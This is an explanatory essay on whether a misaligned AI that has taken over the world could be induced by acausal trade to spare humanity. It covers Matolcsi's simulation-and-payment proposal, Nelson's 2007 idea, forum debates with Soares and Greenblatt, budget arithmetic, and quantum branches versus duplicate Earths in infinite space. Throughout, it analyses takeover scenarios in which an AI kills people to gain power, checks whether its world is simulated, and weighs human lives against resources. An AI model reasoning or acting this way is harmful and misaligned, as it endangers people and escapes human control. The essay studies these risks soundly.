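# Could a misaligned AI be paid to spare humanity if there are no parallel quantum branches? Duplicate Earths, inflationary multiverses and alien civilizations as trading partners

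## The proposed trade and what it needs from other worlds

A misaligned AI is an artificial intligence whose goals its makers did not intend. Researchers worry most about a takeover, in which such a system becomes capable enough to seize control of the world and humans lose all say in what happens next. Humans could lose power and still survive, but an AI that cared nothing for them would probably kill them as a side effect, as its industry made the planet unlivable. In a small literature, most of it on internet forums, people have discussed whether anything could give such an AI a reason to leave humans alone. One proposal is to pay it. The humans under its control would have nothing left to offer, but there may be other worlds in which humans, or beings like them, kept control of their own AI. Those civilizations might devote a small part of their vast resources to whatever the misaligned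 AI wants, provided that it spares the humans under its control.

In most versions nothing can travel between the two worlds, so the exchange has to be an acausal trade, in which parties who cannot communicate each act on a prediction of what the other does. Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible to exist anywhere (a stock example of a pointless goal), and a distant civilization wants humans to survive anywhere. The civilization works out what the AI would do with a helpless human population, and makes paperclips if it predicts that the AI would spare them. The AI works out that the civilization reasons this way, so it knows that more paperclips exist if it is the kind of AI that spares humans, though it will never see them. It could not get the paperclips and kill the humans anyway, because a competent predictor would have foreseen the killing and made none.

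The civilizations usually proposed as the paying side are in other quantum branches. On the many-worlds view of quantum mechanics, every outcome of a quantum event occurs, each in its own branch of reality. Branches that split from ours last year or last century would hold civilizations much like this one, and perhaps some of them built an AI that did what they wanted. Each branch has a weight, which physicists and forum writers often call its measure, and which plays the role of probability. If a quantum event has a one-in-four chance of going a certain way, the branches where it goes that way hold a quarter of the weight. "Measure" is also used for regions of a very large universe, or for worlds in general, to mean how much each one counts in a total.

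### Ten planets for one

David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, a post on the forum LessWrong dated 29 September, turned this loose idea into a concrete plan. In the plan, some civilization builds a superintelligent AI that shares its aims, spreads over a large part of the universe, and sets aside a small fraction of its resources for simulations. Each simulation contains a society on the verge of building advanced AI, in enough detail that a young AI inside it, just clever enough to take over its world, cannot tell the simulation from reality. If computers cannot run such detailed simulations, Matolcsi would use physical planets with fake stars in the sky. In some of these worlds the local AI is misaligned and takes over, and the operators watch what it does next.

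To pass, the AI must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people alone. It must then rewrite its code so that it can never harm them, and let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must make that change before it is intelligent or well informed enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. The operators then reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe, to use as it likes except to torture sentient beings. If the AI harms the humans, or starts testing whether its world is real before changing its code, the operators stop it and give it at most a server to run on.

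A misaligned AI that takes over a real planet can't tell that it isn't in a simulation. If successful civilizations run many simulations, most AIs with its experiences are simulated. By sparing humanity, a paperclip maximizer in this position loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it is simulated, so it leaves the humans alive. As it spreads to other galaxies, it will become more confident that its world is real, because hardly anyone would simulate that much. Matolcsi therefore insists that the AI write the constraint to spare humanity into its code before then.

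He also posted a list of rewards. An AI that leaves humanity alone would earn ten planets, minus a deduction proportional to the number of people it kills while taking power. Permanently leaving some free human population alive would earn two. Killing everyone physically but preserving their minds as software in a virtual environment would also earn two, if his advisers assure him that the copies have experiences like those of the originals. Improvements to Earth that its inhabitants do not really object to would earn ten more.

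Matolcsi concedes in a footnote that his proposal involves no trick, despite its title, and he regards the whole scheme as acausal trade described in a friendlier way. Worlds where humanity succeeded give up ten planets each, and worlds where it failed keep one that they would have lost. The payer uses the simulation only to learn what an AI of a given kind would do, so any other accurate prediction would work. Both sides can gain because they value planets differently. A paperclip maximizer values ten planets ten times as much as one, wherever they are. Many humans would say that the planet where everybody they know is still alive is worth far more than the ten-billionth planet of a galactic civilization. Matolcsi admits that someone who counts only total happiness should refuse, because by that measure the payer swaps ten planets for one.

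Several readers thought Matolcsi should have dropped the simulations. Lucius Bushnaq pointed out in the comments that an AI that has won could run its own simulations, in which AIs that kill their makers do well. If humans had only a tiny chance of winning, the AI would have far more resources for this than they would. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called the repeated simulating mostly a distraction from the sound core idea of trade between worlds. Matolcsi largely agreed in the case of ideal reasoners, for whom a million simulations that pay ten planets each are no better than a single prediction that pays ten million. An AI that uses updateless decision theory follows the policy that looked best before it learned which situation it was in, so it would keep the bargain even if it were certain that its world was real. Matolcsi kept the simulations for AIs that reason less ideally. From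 here on, the total payment matters, not the number of simulated copies that receive it.

### Nelson's promise

Matolcsi credits the idea to Rolf Nelson, who posted it to the SL4 mailing list in 2007, and notes that it appears briefly in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as "anthropic capture". Nelson imagined a rogue AI that wanted only to carry out some calculation to 400 decimal places and was about to turn the Earth into computer hardware to do it. Decades ahead, Nelson would publicly promise what he would do if a friendly AI came about instead. He would have it build a copy of the rogue AI, feed the copy the observations the original would have had, and run it up to the moment of decision. If the copy chose to destroy the Earth, he would shut it down, but if it chose not to, he would let it finish its calculation. The rogue AI, having read the whole internet, would know of the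 promise and could not be sure whether it was the original or the copy.

Nelson developed this in a series of blog posts between October and December. In the last, *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), he noted that the philosopher Adam Elga had argued in 2004, with some discomfort, that a rational Dr. Evil should let himself be deterred in a similar way. In an earlier post, Nelson proposed what he called the Open Promise, in which people would commit now to keeping whatever promise a friendly AI later judged most useful, as long as this took no more than about one part in 100,000 of their resources. He thought the chance of success was small, though not negligible given the stakes. The AI might destroy the world before it thought about simulations. Its makers might have built in an axiom that its world is real. Its goals might refer only to things outside any simulation.

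Nelson's version combined payment with a threat of punishment, and Matolcsi dropped the threat. He thinks it is wrong to punish simulated AIs and suspects that a clever one would ignore the threat anyway, so in his version simulated AIs that defect still get their server. Payment is then the AI's only incentive to accept the trade, which raises the question of how much payment is enough.

### The budget condition

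Suppose that in a fraction *p* of the relevant worlds, by weight, a civilization kept control of its future and can act as a payer. In the rest, with weight 1 − *p*, a misaligned AI took over. Suppose too that each world contains one unit of resources. An AI that spares its makers gives up a fraction *c* of the resources it could otherwise have had. The payers spend, on average, a fraction *f* of their resources on things the AIs want.

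If the AIs all adopt the policy of sparing, they lose *c* in each of their own worlds, which comes to *c*(1 − *p*) once one counts each world by its weight. They gain *f* in each of the payers' worlds, or *fp* in total. An AI that values resources linearly, so that twice as much matter is exactly twice as good, will accept if the gain at least covers the loss:

*fp* ≥ *c*(1 − *p*), and therefore *f* ≥ *c*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

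Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, stated the same condition in a comment under Matolcsi's post: across all worlds, weighted by how much each counts, the resources devoted to rescue must exceed those needed to keep the original civilizations going.

Matolcsi's upper estimate for *c* is one part in 100 million. If payers hold half the weight, *f* is the same. He illustrates this by imagining the universe divided equally among the roughly eight billion people now alive, in which case 80 of them could cover the payment from their own shares. If payers hold 1% of the weight, each has 99 AI-run worlds to pay for, and *f* rises to about one in a million. If they hold a billionth, *f* is 10, meaning they would need ten times everything they own.

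The table repeats the sum for two smaller values of *c* that come up in the debate.

| Cost of sparing (*c*) | Payers hold 50% | Payers hold 1% | Payers hold one billionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in a million | ten times their resources |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | about 1 in 10 million | practically everything |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a trillion | about 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in 1,000 |

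The condition can be rearranged to show that a budget of *f* is enough when the payers' weight, *p*, is at least *c*/(*c* + *f*). If they offer ten planets for one, *f* is ten times *c*, and they need at least one-eleventh of the weight, about 9%. Matolcsi calls the ten a made-up number and would let the successful civilization raise it once it has worked out how likely its own success had been. Greenblatt suggested a total budget of around one part in 10 million, and Matolcsi thought enough people would readily contribute something on that scale. With *c* at one in 100 million, this budget again requires 9% of the weight. It would be too small for the 1% case, but just enough if *c* were one in a billion. With *c* at one in 100 million, Nelson's more generous ceiling of one part in 100,000 would be enough for weights down to about 0.1%.

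Once *p* falls below *c*, no amount of generosity helps, because *f* cannot exceed 1. Both defenders of the trade recognise this. Matolcsi wrote that odds of one in a billion would make it "rough" to pay for a year of an AI's time, and Greenblatt used the same word for a case where one branch in ten billion survives.

If the payers' universes are a thousand times richer than the AIs', *f* falls by a factor of a thousand. *f* is an average over all the successful civilizations, so if most of them decline to pay, it rises in proportion for the rest. Linear valuation is a pessimistic assumption, because an AI that wanted only to survive, or to finish some large but limited task, would lose almost nothing by giving up a planet and might do a lot for a better chance of reaching its goal. Matolcsi hoped to get much more than one planet from such an AI, perhaps even a successor that served humanity.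 Greenblatt replied that every other civilization would be trying to exploit the same weakness, so the AI could demand more, and Matolcsi accepted that this part of his plan would probably fail.

### What it costs an AI to leave humans alone

An AI that can reach billions of galaxies would give up a negligible share of its resources by sparing one planet. It would lose more from the delay. The quickest way to launch a fleet of probes might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory, and an AI that has to keep the planet habitable, or build its first industry on Mars, would start later.

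Starting late permanently reduces the territory within reach because the expansion of space is speeding up. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, uses "the affectable universe" for the region that anything leaving Earth today could ever reach. It is a sphere with a radius of about 16.5 billion light-years, measured at today's distances, and contains less than 5% of the galaxies now visible. Matolcsi cites a loss of three galaxies for each year of delay, but Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, puts the yearly loss at only about one part in five billion of what is within reach.

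Matolcsi got the figure of one part in 100 million by assuming that other expanding civilizations might take the space that a delayed AI fails to claim. He argues that they can hardly be closer than about 100 million light-years, or one of them would have reached Earth already. He seems to have reasoned that even at the speed of light, a year's delay moves the frontier by at most one light-year, which is one part in 100 million of that distance. Volume goes with the cube of distance, so an AI with such neighbours on all sides would lose nearer three parts in 100 million, but the difference hardly matters at this level of precision. Without neighbours, the loss is about fifty times smaller.

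A year may also be too long. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose forum comments on this subject many of the others cite, guessed that keeping the Earth livable would slow an AI down by closer to a month, and that killing humans would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. At Ord's rate, a month's delay would lose the AI about one part in 60 billion, which is within that range. These are all estimates, and they depend on how fast an AI economy could grow in its first weeks, which nobody knows, and on the AI being patient enough to judge a delay by its effect on the very long run.

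Habryka doubted that the estimate included everything the AI would give up by sparing humanity. Until the AI has secured its position, he argued, each extra year on a planet it isn't free to use fully is another year in which a rival AI could appear or an asteroid could strike. He granted that an AI that had already secured victory might give up little by sparing humans, though he still thought it would be too much to be worthwhile.

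Greenblatt drew a similar line, which limits what the trade could achieve. In his comments he put the payment needed to keep an AI from killing people at between a billionth and a ten-millionth of resources, but warned that this range applies once the AI has nearly complete control. A much larger payment would be needed to change the takeover itself, or to make the AI hold back while rival AIs race each other and a few days decide who wins. If killing a billion people improves an AI's odds of taking over by even one percentage point, its expected gain is a hundredth of everything it could hope to own, a million times the *c* of one in 100 million. The AI would also have to make this sacrifice early, when it may not yet be able to predict distant payers well enough to know whether they would reward it. Matolcsi concedes that his AI would not bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason, but would attack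 the United States if that brought it closer to power, even if offered ten planets not to.

A year later, Greenblatt estimated the death toll in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025). If misaligned AIs take over, he expects about half of the people then living to die, and he puts the chance of literal extinction at about 25%. He estimates a 15% chance of extinction from industrial expansion, about another 5% from the takeover itself, and another 4% from AIs that actively want humans dead. Even if humanity survives the later expansion, he expects the takeover to kill around a quarter of people on average. His estimate of what the AIs would give up by sparing humanity is lower than in the 2024 discussion. He thinks that keeping people physically alive would probably delay expansion by less than a month and take well under a billionth of the AIs' eventual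 resources, while keeping them only as software might take a trillionth.

Sparing humanity would require so little of the AIs that a very weak motive could be enough. Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that they would have at least a weak motive, and about 70% likely that they would have one and that it would suffice. It might not suffice if the AIs are impatient, are locked in an industrial race, or never get round to something that matters so little to them. Both percentages cover all the motives he counts, and payment from other worlds is only one of them. An AI might also care slightly about humans for reasons of its own, or expect to meet aliens who do. He describes the notes as low-effort, and one reader put the chance of even a weak motive at no more than 10 to 15%. Trade with other branches contributed only one percentage point of that, because the reader thought the surviving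 branches would be too sparse to have much to offer.

### Four questions for a payer

That reader's objection concerns *p*. Estimates of *c* differ by several orders of magnitude, but after a completed takeover nearly all of them are small enough for a willing payer with a decent share of the weight. It is less clear whether such a payer exists.

Another civilization adds to *p* only if it meets four conditions. First, it must actually exist, at least if the AI cares only about paperclips that somebody really makes. Second, its fate must differ from ours, because a world that lost control to an AI in the same way adds to the number of worlds needing rescue instead of the number that can pay for it. Third, it must be willing to pay, even though it will already be safe when payment is due and will have other uses for its galaxies. Fourth, it must be able to work out whom to pay. Resources spent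 on some other AI's goals are worth nothing to a paperclip maximizer, so a payer that doesn't know what sort of AI took over, or which civilizations ever existed to fall victim to one, may spend generously to no effect.

Other quantum branches seem to do well on the last two questions. Their inhabitants would share much of our history, might include people who remember fearing the same death, and would have a fair idea of what kinds of AI people like them tend to build. But the branches may fail the first two questions, because many-worlds may be false. In that case, quantum events have single outcomes, the other branches do not exist, and nobody in them can offer the AI anything.

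Or many-worlds may be true but the outcome quantum-robust, meaning that it is the same in almost all branches splitting off from a given moment. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suspects this. He argued in his exchange with Matolcsi that, if humanity fails, the branches in which the same people survive probably hold less than one part in 2^75 of the weight, too little to buy back a single star. Payers would then exist, but there would be too few of them for each lost world to cover the cost, even with everything they owned.

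## Why doubt about alignment does not guarantee surviving branches

Nate Soares, writing as So8res, distinguishes a 20% chance that humanity keeps control of AI from humanity keeping control in 20% of the branches that start from today. If a fifth of the branches did survive, trade would be easy. Each would have to pay for only four others, which would take four parts in 100 million of its resources on Matolcsi's estimate. Soares had argued in 2022, in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, that even an AI with a sophisticated decision theory cooperates only when it gets more of what it wants that way. He drew the distinction when a reader asked about trade with branches where alignment had worked. He guessed that the result is "grossly overdetermined", or quantum-robust, meaning that nearly all branches turn out the same way, though we don't yet know which way.

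### Credence and share

A person's credence (degree of belief) that humanity will survive can differ from the share of branches in which it does. Someone who has never looked up the millionth digit of pi might be 10% confident that it is a seven, but the digit is the same in every branch. Doubt about a fact that mathematics or computation already fixes is called logical uncertainty. How hard it is to align a very capable AI is at least partly a fact of this kind.

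Soares gave an example in the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. Suppose you are split evenly between two hypotheses about computer science: either alignment is easy enough for a civilization like ours to bumble into, or it is far beyond us. Nearly every branch survives in the first case and nearly every branch fails in the second, because luck makes little difference in either. A 50% credence is reasonable here, but neither hypothesis implies that half the branches survive.

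This is bad for the trade, which needs both payers and misaligned AIs to pay. If alignment is easy, there are plenty of payers but hardly any misaligned AIs. If it is far beyond us, misaligned AIs have humans at their mercy in nearly every branch, and hardly anyone can make them an offer. Habryka described such trades as multiplying whatever success humanity has, so they would add very little in the hard case.

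Real opinions are less tidy than Soares's example. Suppose a forecaster thinks it 15% likely that alignment is easy, 75% likely that it is hopeless, and 10% likely that it is so finely balanced that half the branches survive. Her overall chance of survival is 20% (15 plus half of 10). An AI takeover would all but rule out the easy case, and the balanced case would account for only five of the remaining 80 percentage points. She should then think it only one-sixteenth likely that other branches survived and are rich. A second forecaster, convinced that exactly a fifth of branches survive, would also put the overall chance of survival at 20%, but after a takeover would be certain that such branches exist.

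The AI may also be in doubt. One reader of Matolcsi's post pointed out that it could not know without evidence that humans never had a chance of aligning it, and that it might have to commit itself before gathering any. If it shared the first forecaster's credences, it would spare humanity for an offer of more than 16 times the cost, which payers in the balanced world could easily afford. Another commenter objected that superintelligences can take as long as they like to work this out. The first reader has a point, because most of the cost of sparing humanity comes from delay at the very start, when the AI knows least. But an AI that has just outwitted humanity already has considerable evidence about how competent humans are.

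Soares also mentioned facts outside mathematics that help settle the outcome, such as how well the public responds to argument and how sensibly governments would act if public opinion shifted. A different history could have produced a different public and different governments. By now, though, both may be so firmly set that chance events, such as Soares's examples of a few epileptic seizures and a well-placed thunderstorm, could not change the outcome.

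### Seventy-five coin flips

Soares used a numerical example to show how survivors could be too rare to have anything to offer. Suppose humanity wins only if 75 quantum events all go the right way, each with even odds. Each event halves the weight, so the surviving branches hold 2^-75 of the total, or about one part in 3.8 × 10^22. Because each star counts by the weight of its branch, the survivors would have to hand over 2^75 of their own stars to match one in the lost branches. Soares wrote that they would struggle to do this even if they gave up all their matter.

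The arithmetic is roughly right. *A Map of the Universe*, by Gott, Jurić and colleagues, estimates that the observable universe contains about 6 × 10^22 stars, assuming five billion stars per cubic megaparsec out to a distance of 14,000 megaparsecs (a megaparsec is about 3.3 million light-years). Someone who owned all of those stars could trade them for about one and a half stars at Soares's exchange rate.

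But a civilization can trade only with resources it can reach. Gott and colleagues put the limit for anything setting out now at 4,740 megaparsecs. At the same density, that region contains about 2 × 10^21 stars, around 4% of the observable total, which is in line with Ord's 5% ceiling for galaxies. A payer of weight 2^-75 could then buy about a seventeenth of a star, and would need a weight nearer 2^-71 to buy a whole one. The difference of four coin flips hardly matters, because nobody knows the real number to within a factor of ten.

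A bigger problem is that the payment has to cover much more than one star, because the AI's main loss is the delay. If the delay loses it one part in 100 million of the reachable universe, that is about 22 trillion stars. Even one part in a trillion is about two billion. The trade therefore fails long before the 71st coin flip. The table shows the largest number of even-odds coincidences that can separate a lost world from the survivors with the payment still covering the AI's loss. The last column uses the budget Greenblatt suggested.

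| What the AI gives up | Payers spend everything | Payers spend one part in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| One star | about 71 | about 48 |
| 1 in a trillion of its resources | about 40 | about 17 |
| 1 in a billion | about 30 | about 7 |
| 1 in 100 million | about 27 | about 3 |

On the least favourable line, payers with that budget cannot save even a civilization that needed only four lucky breaks and got none. So defenders of the trade need to show that survivors have far more weight than 2^-75.

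Soares offered 2^-75 as the threshold for buying a star, and said he had not tried to work out humanity's odds when he chose the 75. He thinks the actual share of branches in which the same people survive is far below that threshold. Elsewhere in the thread, he supposed that humanity survives in one in a billion of the branches where it might have died. He said this seemed high to him, although he rated humanity's actual chances as better than one in a billion. These views are consistent because his credence that humanity will survive is different from the share of those branches in which it does.

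As a rule of thumb, Soares suggests that to rescue a population that would otherwise fail, chance would have to supply about as many bits of information as the population still lacks to specify a friendly AI. Even one page of missing knowledge would be thousands of bits, and each bit halves the weight of the surviving branches.

This rule covers only one route to survival, in which random events more or less produce the missing science. Matolcsi imagined a different one. A nuclear attack on Taiwan halts chip development, while the president of El Salvador is persuaded to legalise experiments on designer babies, and they work. This route doesn't require random events to encode any computer science. The surviving branches together weigh at least as much as the most likely single route, so Soares needs every route to be extremely improbable. But a route that only provides more time helps only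 if somebody eventually uses that time well.

### How far back to look for survivors

In his post, Matolcsi asked why anyone should count branches from the present when they could count from 200 years ago. The AI in his proposal needs only to believe that there are other civilizations, not necessarily containing the same people, that are similar enough to ours that his writing the proposal here is evidence that someone there makes a similar one.

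Soares replied that there is a trade-off over when the branches split. If they split after people can already see the skies darken and hear the self-replicating factories coming, the other branches contain the same individuals, with the same memories and every reason to care, but almost all of them die too. At the other extreme is all evolved life, some of which surely survives but has an enormous number of lost civilizations to think about. Earlier splits give better odds, and Soares expected a sharp improvement before certain points of no return. He did not know when those were, but guessed weeks, months or years before the end rather than decades, because over decades chance replaces much of the population. He also had no idea how many lucky bits it would take in the 1880s to replace Hitler with a charismatic statesman who loved science and had the right influence on later culture.

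Survivors in branches that split from ours longer ago may care less about us. Soares expects them to look first to populations closer to their own, such as versions of themselves that nearly died. He also thinks people are very quick to disown their other selves. He once watched a friend lose a quantum coin toss for a treat and mourn that a different person would get to eat it. If people can disown their other selves within seconds, we can't count on the goodwill of someone whose history split from ours in 1950. Greenblatt was more hopeful, because many people now over 50 would exist on both sides of a split 35 years ago and would care about the other versions of themselves and their children. He guessed that a split that old would reduce survivors' generosity by less than a factor of ten.

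The number of lost populations is a weaker objection than it looks. As Matolcsi replied, an earlier split adds surviving branches as well as lost ones, and only the ratio between them matters. If both numbers double, each surviving world still has the same number of lost worlds to save.

The share of survivors in the larger family is what matters, as one of Soares's examples shows. Suppose that one branch in a billion resembles dath ilan, a fictional and much better organised Earth, and survives, while the rest resemble ours and fail. Each surviving civilization flips 30 quantum coins to pick one of the billion lost ones, and spends a millionth of its resources on it. Every lost world then receives, on average, one part in a quadrillion of a universe (Soares wrote a quintillion, which seems to be a slip). That is about two million stars, which is more than enough to keep a few humans alive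 somewhere, but only a thousandth of even the lowest estimate of what an AI would lose by sparing them.

Soares doubts that counting branches that split off earlier raises the share that survive enough, however far back one goes. He was sceptical that humanity survives in anything close to 1% of branches, even counting all that have split off in the past 12,000 years, because he thinks its failure is tied to how recorded history went. At 1%, the payers would easily have enough resources for the trade.

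### What one birth can change

Matolcsi and Greenblatt thought Soares's view of quantum chance was hard to reconcile with his choice of career. A microscopic disturbance can change which sperm reaches an egg, so a quantum event decided whether Soares or a less gifted sibling was born. Matolcsi argued that if all the quantum events of the past 50 years could shift the odds of survival by no more than 2^-75, then Soares's life's work could shift them by no more than that, and he would do more good by buying bed nets against malaria.

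Greenblatt turned this into a calculation by supposing that Soares was 35 and that the probability of an AI takeover would be one in 10 billion higher if Soares had never existed. A much smaller effect would be surprising for someone who had chosen this work. For his existence to make that much difference, the probability of avoiding a takeover must be at least one in 10 billion. So among the branches that split off around the time of his birth, those where humanity survives must hold something like one part in 10 billion of the weight, which is trillions of times more than 2^-75.

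For a split only ten years back, Greenblatt used smaller accidents. About ten lucky bits might change the weather or somebody's infection, sparing Soares an illness and giving him an extra week of work. One week is about a thousandth of a 20-year career, so the effect would be about a thousandth of the original, or one part in 10 trillion. Greenblatt was sure there were more efficient ways to use the luck.

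Matolcsi applied the argument to a single year. He put the chance that somebody as important to the field as Soares dies, falls seriously ill or is ruined by a scandal at no less than 0.1% a year, and lesser misfortunes often cost people weeks of work. He estimated that a year from now, a branch luckier than 90% of the others will have had about a hundredth of a year more work of Soares's quality than a typical branch. If survival is as insensitive to luck as Soares seemed to believe, a full year of that work could reduce the risk by at most 2^-62. Matolcsi admitted that even this might be worth doing with the whole future at stake, but at 2^-100 he would recommend working on malaria instead.

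Part of the disagreement was about wording. Soares had written that the outcome would have to turn on a few atoms "at the last minute", and Matolcsi had taken him to mean the last 60 seconds. Soares explained that he had left the phrase vague on purpose, and that he was confident only about people who can already hear the factories. He readily agreed that 50 years ago 75 lucky bits would very likely have been enough, since that is a lot of rerolls of the population. For a split today, his best guess was that saving a doomed Earth would take more than 75 bits, but he said he hadn't thought about it in detail and might not be thinking creatively enough. Matolcsi didn't see why the difference between years and decades mattered so much. He asked whether, if the odds were tolerable 40 years ago, he should simply plead with everyone over 40 to promise to pay.

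Soares asked whether someone in a fully deterministic universe, not knowing whether it will survive, should give up on it. He thought not. He also said that his choices have a point because of the worlds where survival depends on what he does, however many other worlds there are where it doesn't.

I find this a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, and a small calculation shows why.

Suppose Soares is 99% confident that luck could not save humanity, which survives in only 2^-1000 of branches, and 1% confident that the outcome is delicate enough for one researcher to shift the odds of survival by one in 100 million. On average, his existence then shifts those odds by one in 10 billion, exactly the number Greenblatt asked for, so his career makes sense. Yet if an AI does take over, there is about a 99% chance that almost no branches have survivors. Greenblatt acknowledged this problem,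 calling his argument messy because it averages over the logical facts, while the trade depends on what happens across branches once those facts are fixed.

Matolcsi's case is stronger if it rests on chance events in general rather than on careers. Chance affects who is born, who falls ill and which politician hears which pitch. It is hard to believe that over several decades such events together shift the outcome by less than 2^-75, and Soares does not claim that they do. Both sides are guessing about how much chance matters in the last few years before a takeover. Greenblatt said he was very unsure how much a quantum bit changes anything, and nobody in the exchange offered a measurement.

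Even if this point were fully granted, it would not be enough to make the trade work. If survivors hold one part in 10 billion, they must spend 1% of what they own to cover a cost of one in a trillion, and a cost of one in a billion would take ten times what they have. Greenblatt's figure is a lower bound because it counts the effect of only one person. The true share could be far higher, but the argument about births does not show that it is.

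### What a substitute for branches would have to change

If many-worlds is false, other real worlds might replace the missing branches, and their outcomes would only need to vary as much as the branches' would have. But this doesn't help if the outcome is quantum-robust. A trillion planets that match today's Earth, each with its own chance events from now on, would have the same spread of outcomes as the branches, including the same tiny share of survivors. More planets would add payers and worlds to pay for in the same proportion, so there would still be far too few payers for the worlds that need paying for.

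Worlds with a different past might do better, because they could have wiser governments, more persuadable publics or another century to prepare. If humanity fails because of its institutions, some of these worlds should succeed. But to the extent that mathematics determines how hard alignment is, a different history would not change that. If nearly every civilization that reaches our stage is unable to solve it, worlds with very different histories will mostly fail too, and the only possible trading partners will be civilizations much more capable or much more patient than ours.

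## Duplicate Earths in an infinite universe

If many-worlds is false, people much like us may still have kept control of their AI somewhere in ordinary space, on planets too far away for us to observe. The argument that such planets exist has three premises: space is infinite and contains matter throughout, a region of limited size can have only finitely many distinguishable histories, and the starting conditions in each region were random and independent of those elsewhere, giving every possible history some probability. If all three are true, Earth's history so far is one of finitely many possible histories, and it occurs infinitely often across infinitely many regions.

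George Ellis and G. B. Brundrit published an early version of the argument for duplicate Earths in 1979, in "Life in the Infinite Universe". *About the Infinite Repetition of Histories in Space* (Soler Gil and Alfonseca, 2013) presents their argument as starting from an infinite and roughly uniform universe, which must contain infinitely many planets. Life based on DNA arose on at least one of them. Ellis and Brundrit assumed that its probability would stay above zero if conditions were slightly different, so life should arise on infinitely many others. DNA molecules cannot be arbitrarily long, so only finitely many organisms are possible, and each should exist infinitely often. Ellis and Brundrit also saw no reason why a particular history should happen only once. But classical physics allows two histories to differ by arbitrarily small amounts, so they could argue only that histories very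 similar to ours occur elsewhere.

*Many worlds in one* (Garriga and Vilenkin, 2001) argues that identical Earths exist. It considers everything visible from a given planet, going back to when the young universe became transparent. Quantum mechanics limits how finely anyone can describe what happened in such a region, because histories that differ too little interfere with each other and have no separate probabilities. The paper therefore divides the region's space and time into small cells, and the possible values of each physical quantity into bins. A history is then a list of which bin each quantity was in, in each cell. The number of possible histories is finite. It is at most about e^(10^244) with the smallest cells that physics might allow, and the exponent falls below 10^150 with cells the size of an atom.

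They also gave two arguments that don't need the cells. One uses a conjectured upper limit on the entropy of a finite region, which would limit the number of quantum states it can be in. The other assumes that minds work like discrete computers. A region can then contain only finitely many minds, each taking finitely many steps, so only a finite number of different histories can be experienced there. This weaker result would probably be enough for the trade, since two Earths that nobody could tell apart are equally good partners.

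With infinitely many regions and finitely many possible histories, some history must repeat, but it need not be ours. If our history has a chance above zero in each region and the regions develop independently, it occurs infinitely often with probability 1, as Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin point out in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*. An infinite universe could in principle contain our history only once, just as a fair coin could land heads once and then tails forever, but the probability of that is zero.

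### How far away the copies are

*Parallel Universes* (Tegmark, 2003) estimates that the nearest identical copy of you should be about 10^(10^29) metres away. There should be a copy of everything within 100 light-years of here at about 10^(10^91) metres, and a copy of the whole observable universe at about 10^(10^115) metres. The edge of the observable universe is only about 4 × 10^26 metres away.

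The largest distance comes from counting the possible arrangements of protons. No two protons can occupy the same quantum state, so at temperatures up to 100 million degrees the observable universe has room for about 10^115 of them, though it contains only about 10^80. Each of these places can be full or empty, which allows 2^(10^115) arrangements, or roughly 10^(10^115). One would have to search about that many regions of the same size to expect a match. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the distance is the cube root of that number multiplied by the size of one region. Taking the cube root divides the exponent, 10^115, by three, and converting to metres adds about 26 to it. These changes are negligible for an exponent this large, so the distance is still roughly 10^(10^115) metres.

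A sphere of 100 light-years has 10^24 to 10^26 times less volume than the observable universe, which roughly gives the middle figure. The figure for a person is close to the number of protons, neutrons and electrons in a human body. By the same rule of thumb, an atom-by-atom copy of the Earth would be about 10^(10^52) metres away.

Tegmark calls the proton count extremely conservative and expects the nearest copy of a person to be much closer than the distance he calculates from it. Planets form and life evolves by the same processes everywhere, which makes people far more likely than they would be if particles were arranged at random. An Earth that matched ours in everything its inhabitants remember would also be closer than one that matched it atom by atom.

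No signal will ever pass between duplicates if the expansion of space keeps speeding up, but acausal trade doesn't need signals. Garriga and Vilenkin imagined that our descendants might one day travel to other regions and compare histories, but Tegmark noted that continued acceleration would rule this out.

### Single outcomes and infinite space

Suppose a laboratory measures the spin of a particle, with a one-in-four chance of getting "up". If many-worlds is false, this laboratory gets only one result, say "down". But infinite space contains infinitely many laboratories that were identical until the measurement, and a quarter of them get "up". The same goes for the chance events that might decide whether humanity survives AI. Garriga and Vilenkin stress that their picture doesn't depend on how one interprets quantum mechanics. They compare the distant regions to the branches of many-worlds,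 but call the regions "unquestionably real".

Aguirre and Tegmark (2010), in *Born in an Infinite Universe*, worked out what this does to quantum theory itself. They took *N* identical copies of such an experiment, whose combined quantum state is a sum of 2^*N* terms, one for every possible list of results. Let *p* now be the quantum probability of "up". In some terms, the share of "up" results differs from *p* by more than a small margin ε. The combined weight of those terms is at most

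2e^(−2ε²*N*),

which falls towards zero as *N* grows. In an infinite space, all the weight is therefore in terms where every result occurs, and occurs at its quantum frequency. No finite amount of statistics could distinguish one such term from another. If the wavefunction (the mathematical object that describes a quantum state) collapses to one of them, it hardly matters which.

Aguirre and Tegmark mention in a footnote that they used a single quantum measurement to decide the order of their names, so in half of all otherwise identical worlds the paper should list Tegmark first.

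The trade requires only enough copies of Earth, with results that vary independently at roughly the frequencies quantum theory predicts. This is a much weaker requirement than this reinterpretation of quantum theory, and the main single-outcome theories appear to meet it, though in different ways.

In collapse theories, the wavefunction physically collapses to one outcome at random. Each distant copy has its own random collapses, so the frequencies of outcomes across copies follow from the law of large numbers. Some of these theories predict departures from the standard probabilities, but they are too small to matter for the share of planets that survive.

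The laws of Bohmian mechanics are deterministic. Particles always have definite positions, the wavefunction guides them, and an experiment's result depends on exact starting positions that nobody can know in advance. Two laboratories that look identical to everyone in them will usually have slightly different starting positions, so they may get different results. For the results to occur at the quantum frequencies, the positions must vary across space according to the quantum probabilities, which Bohmians already assume in order to recover the ordinary predictions. But because positions can vary continuously, no two planets need ever match exactly, and the argument yields only planets that agree in everything anyone could observe. The Bohmian wavefunction still contains the other branches, but there are no particles in them, and on the usual reading nobody lives there who could pay.

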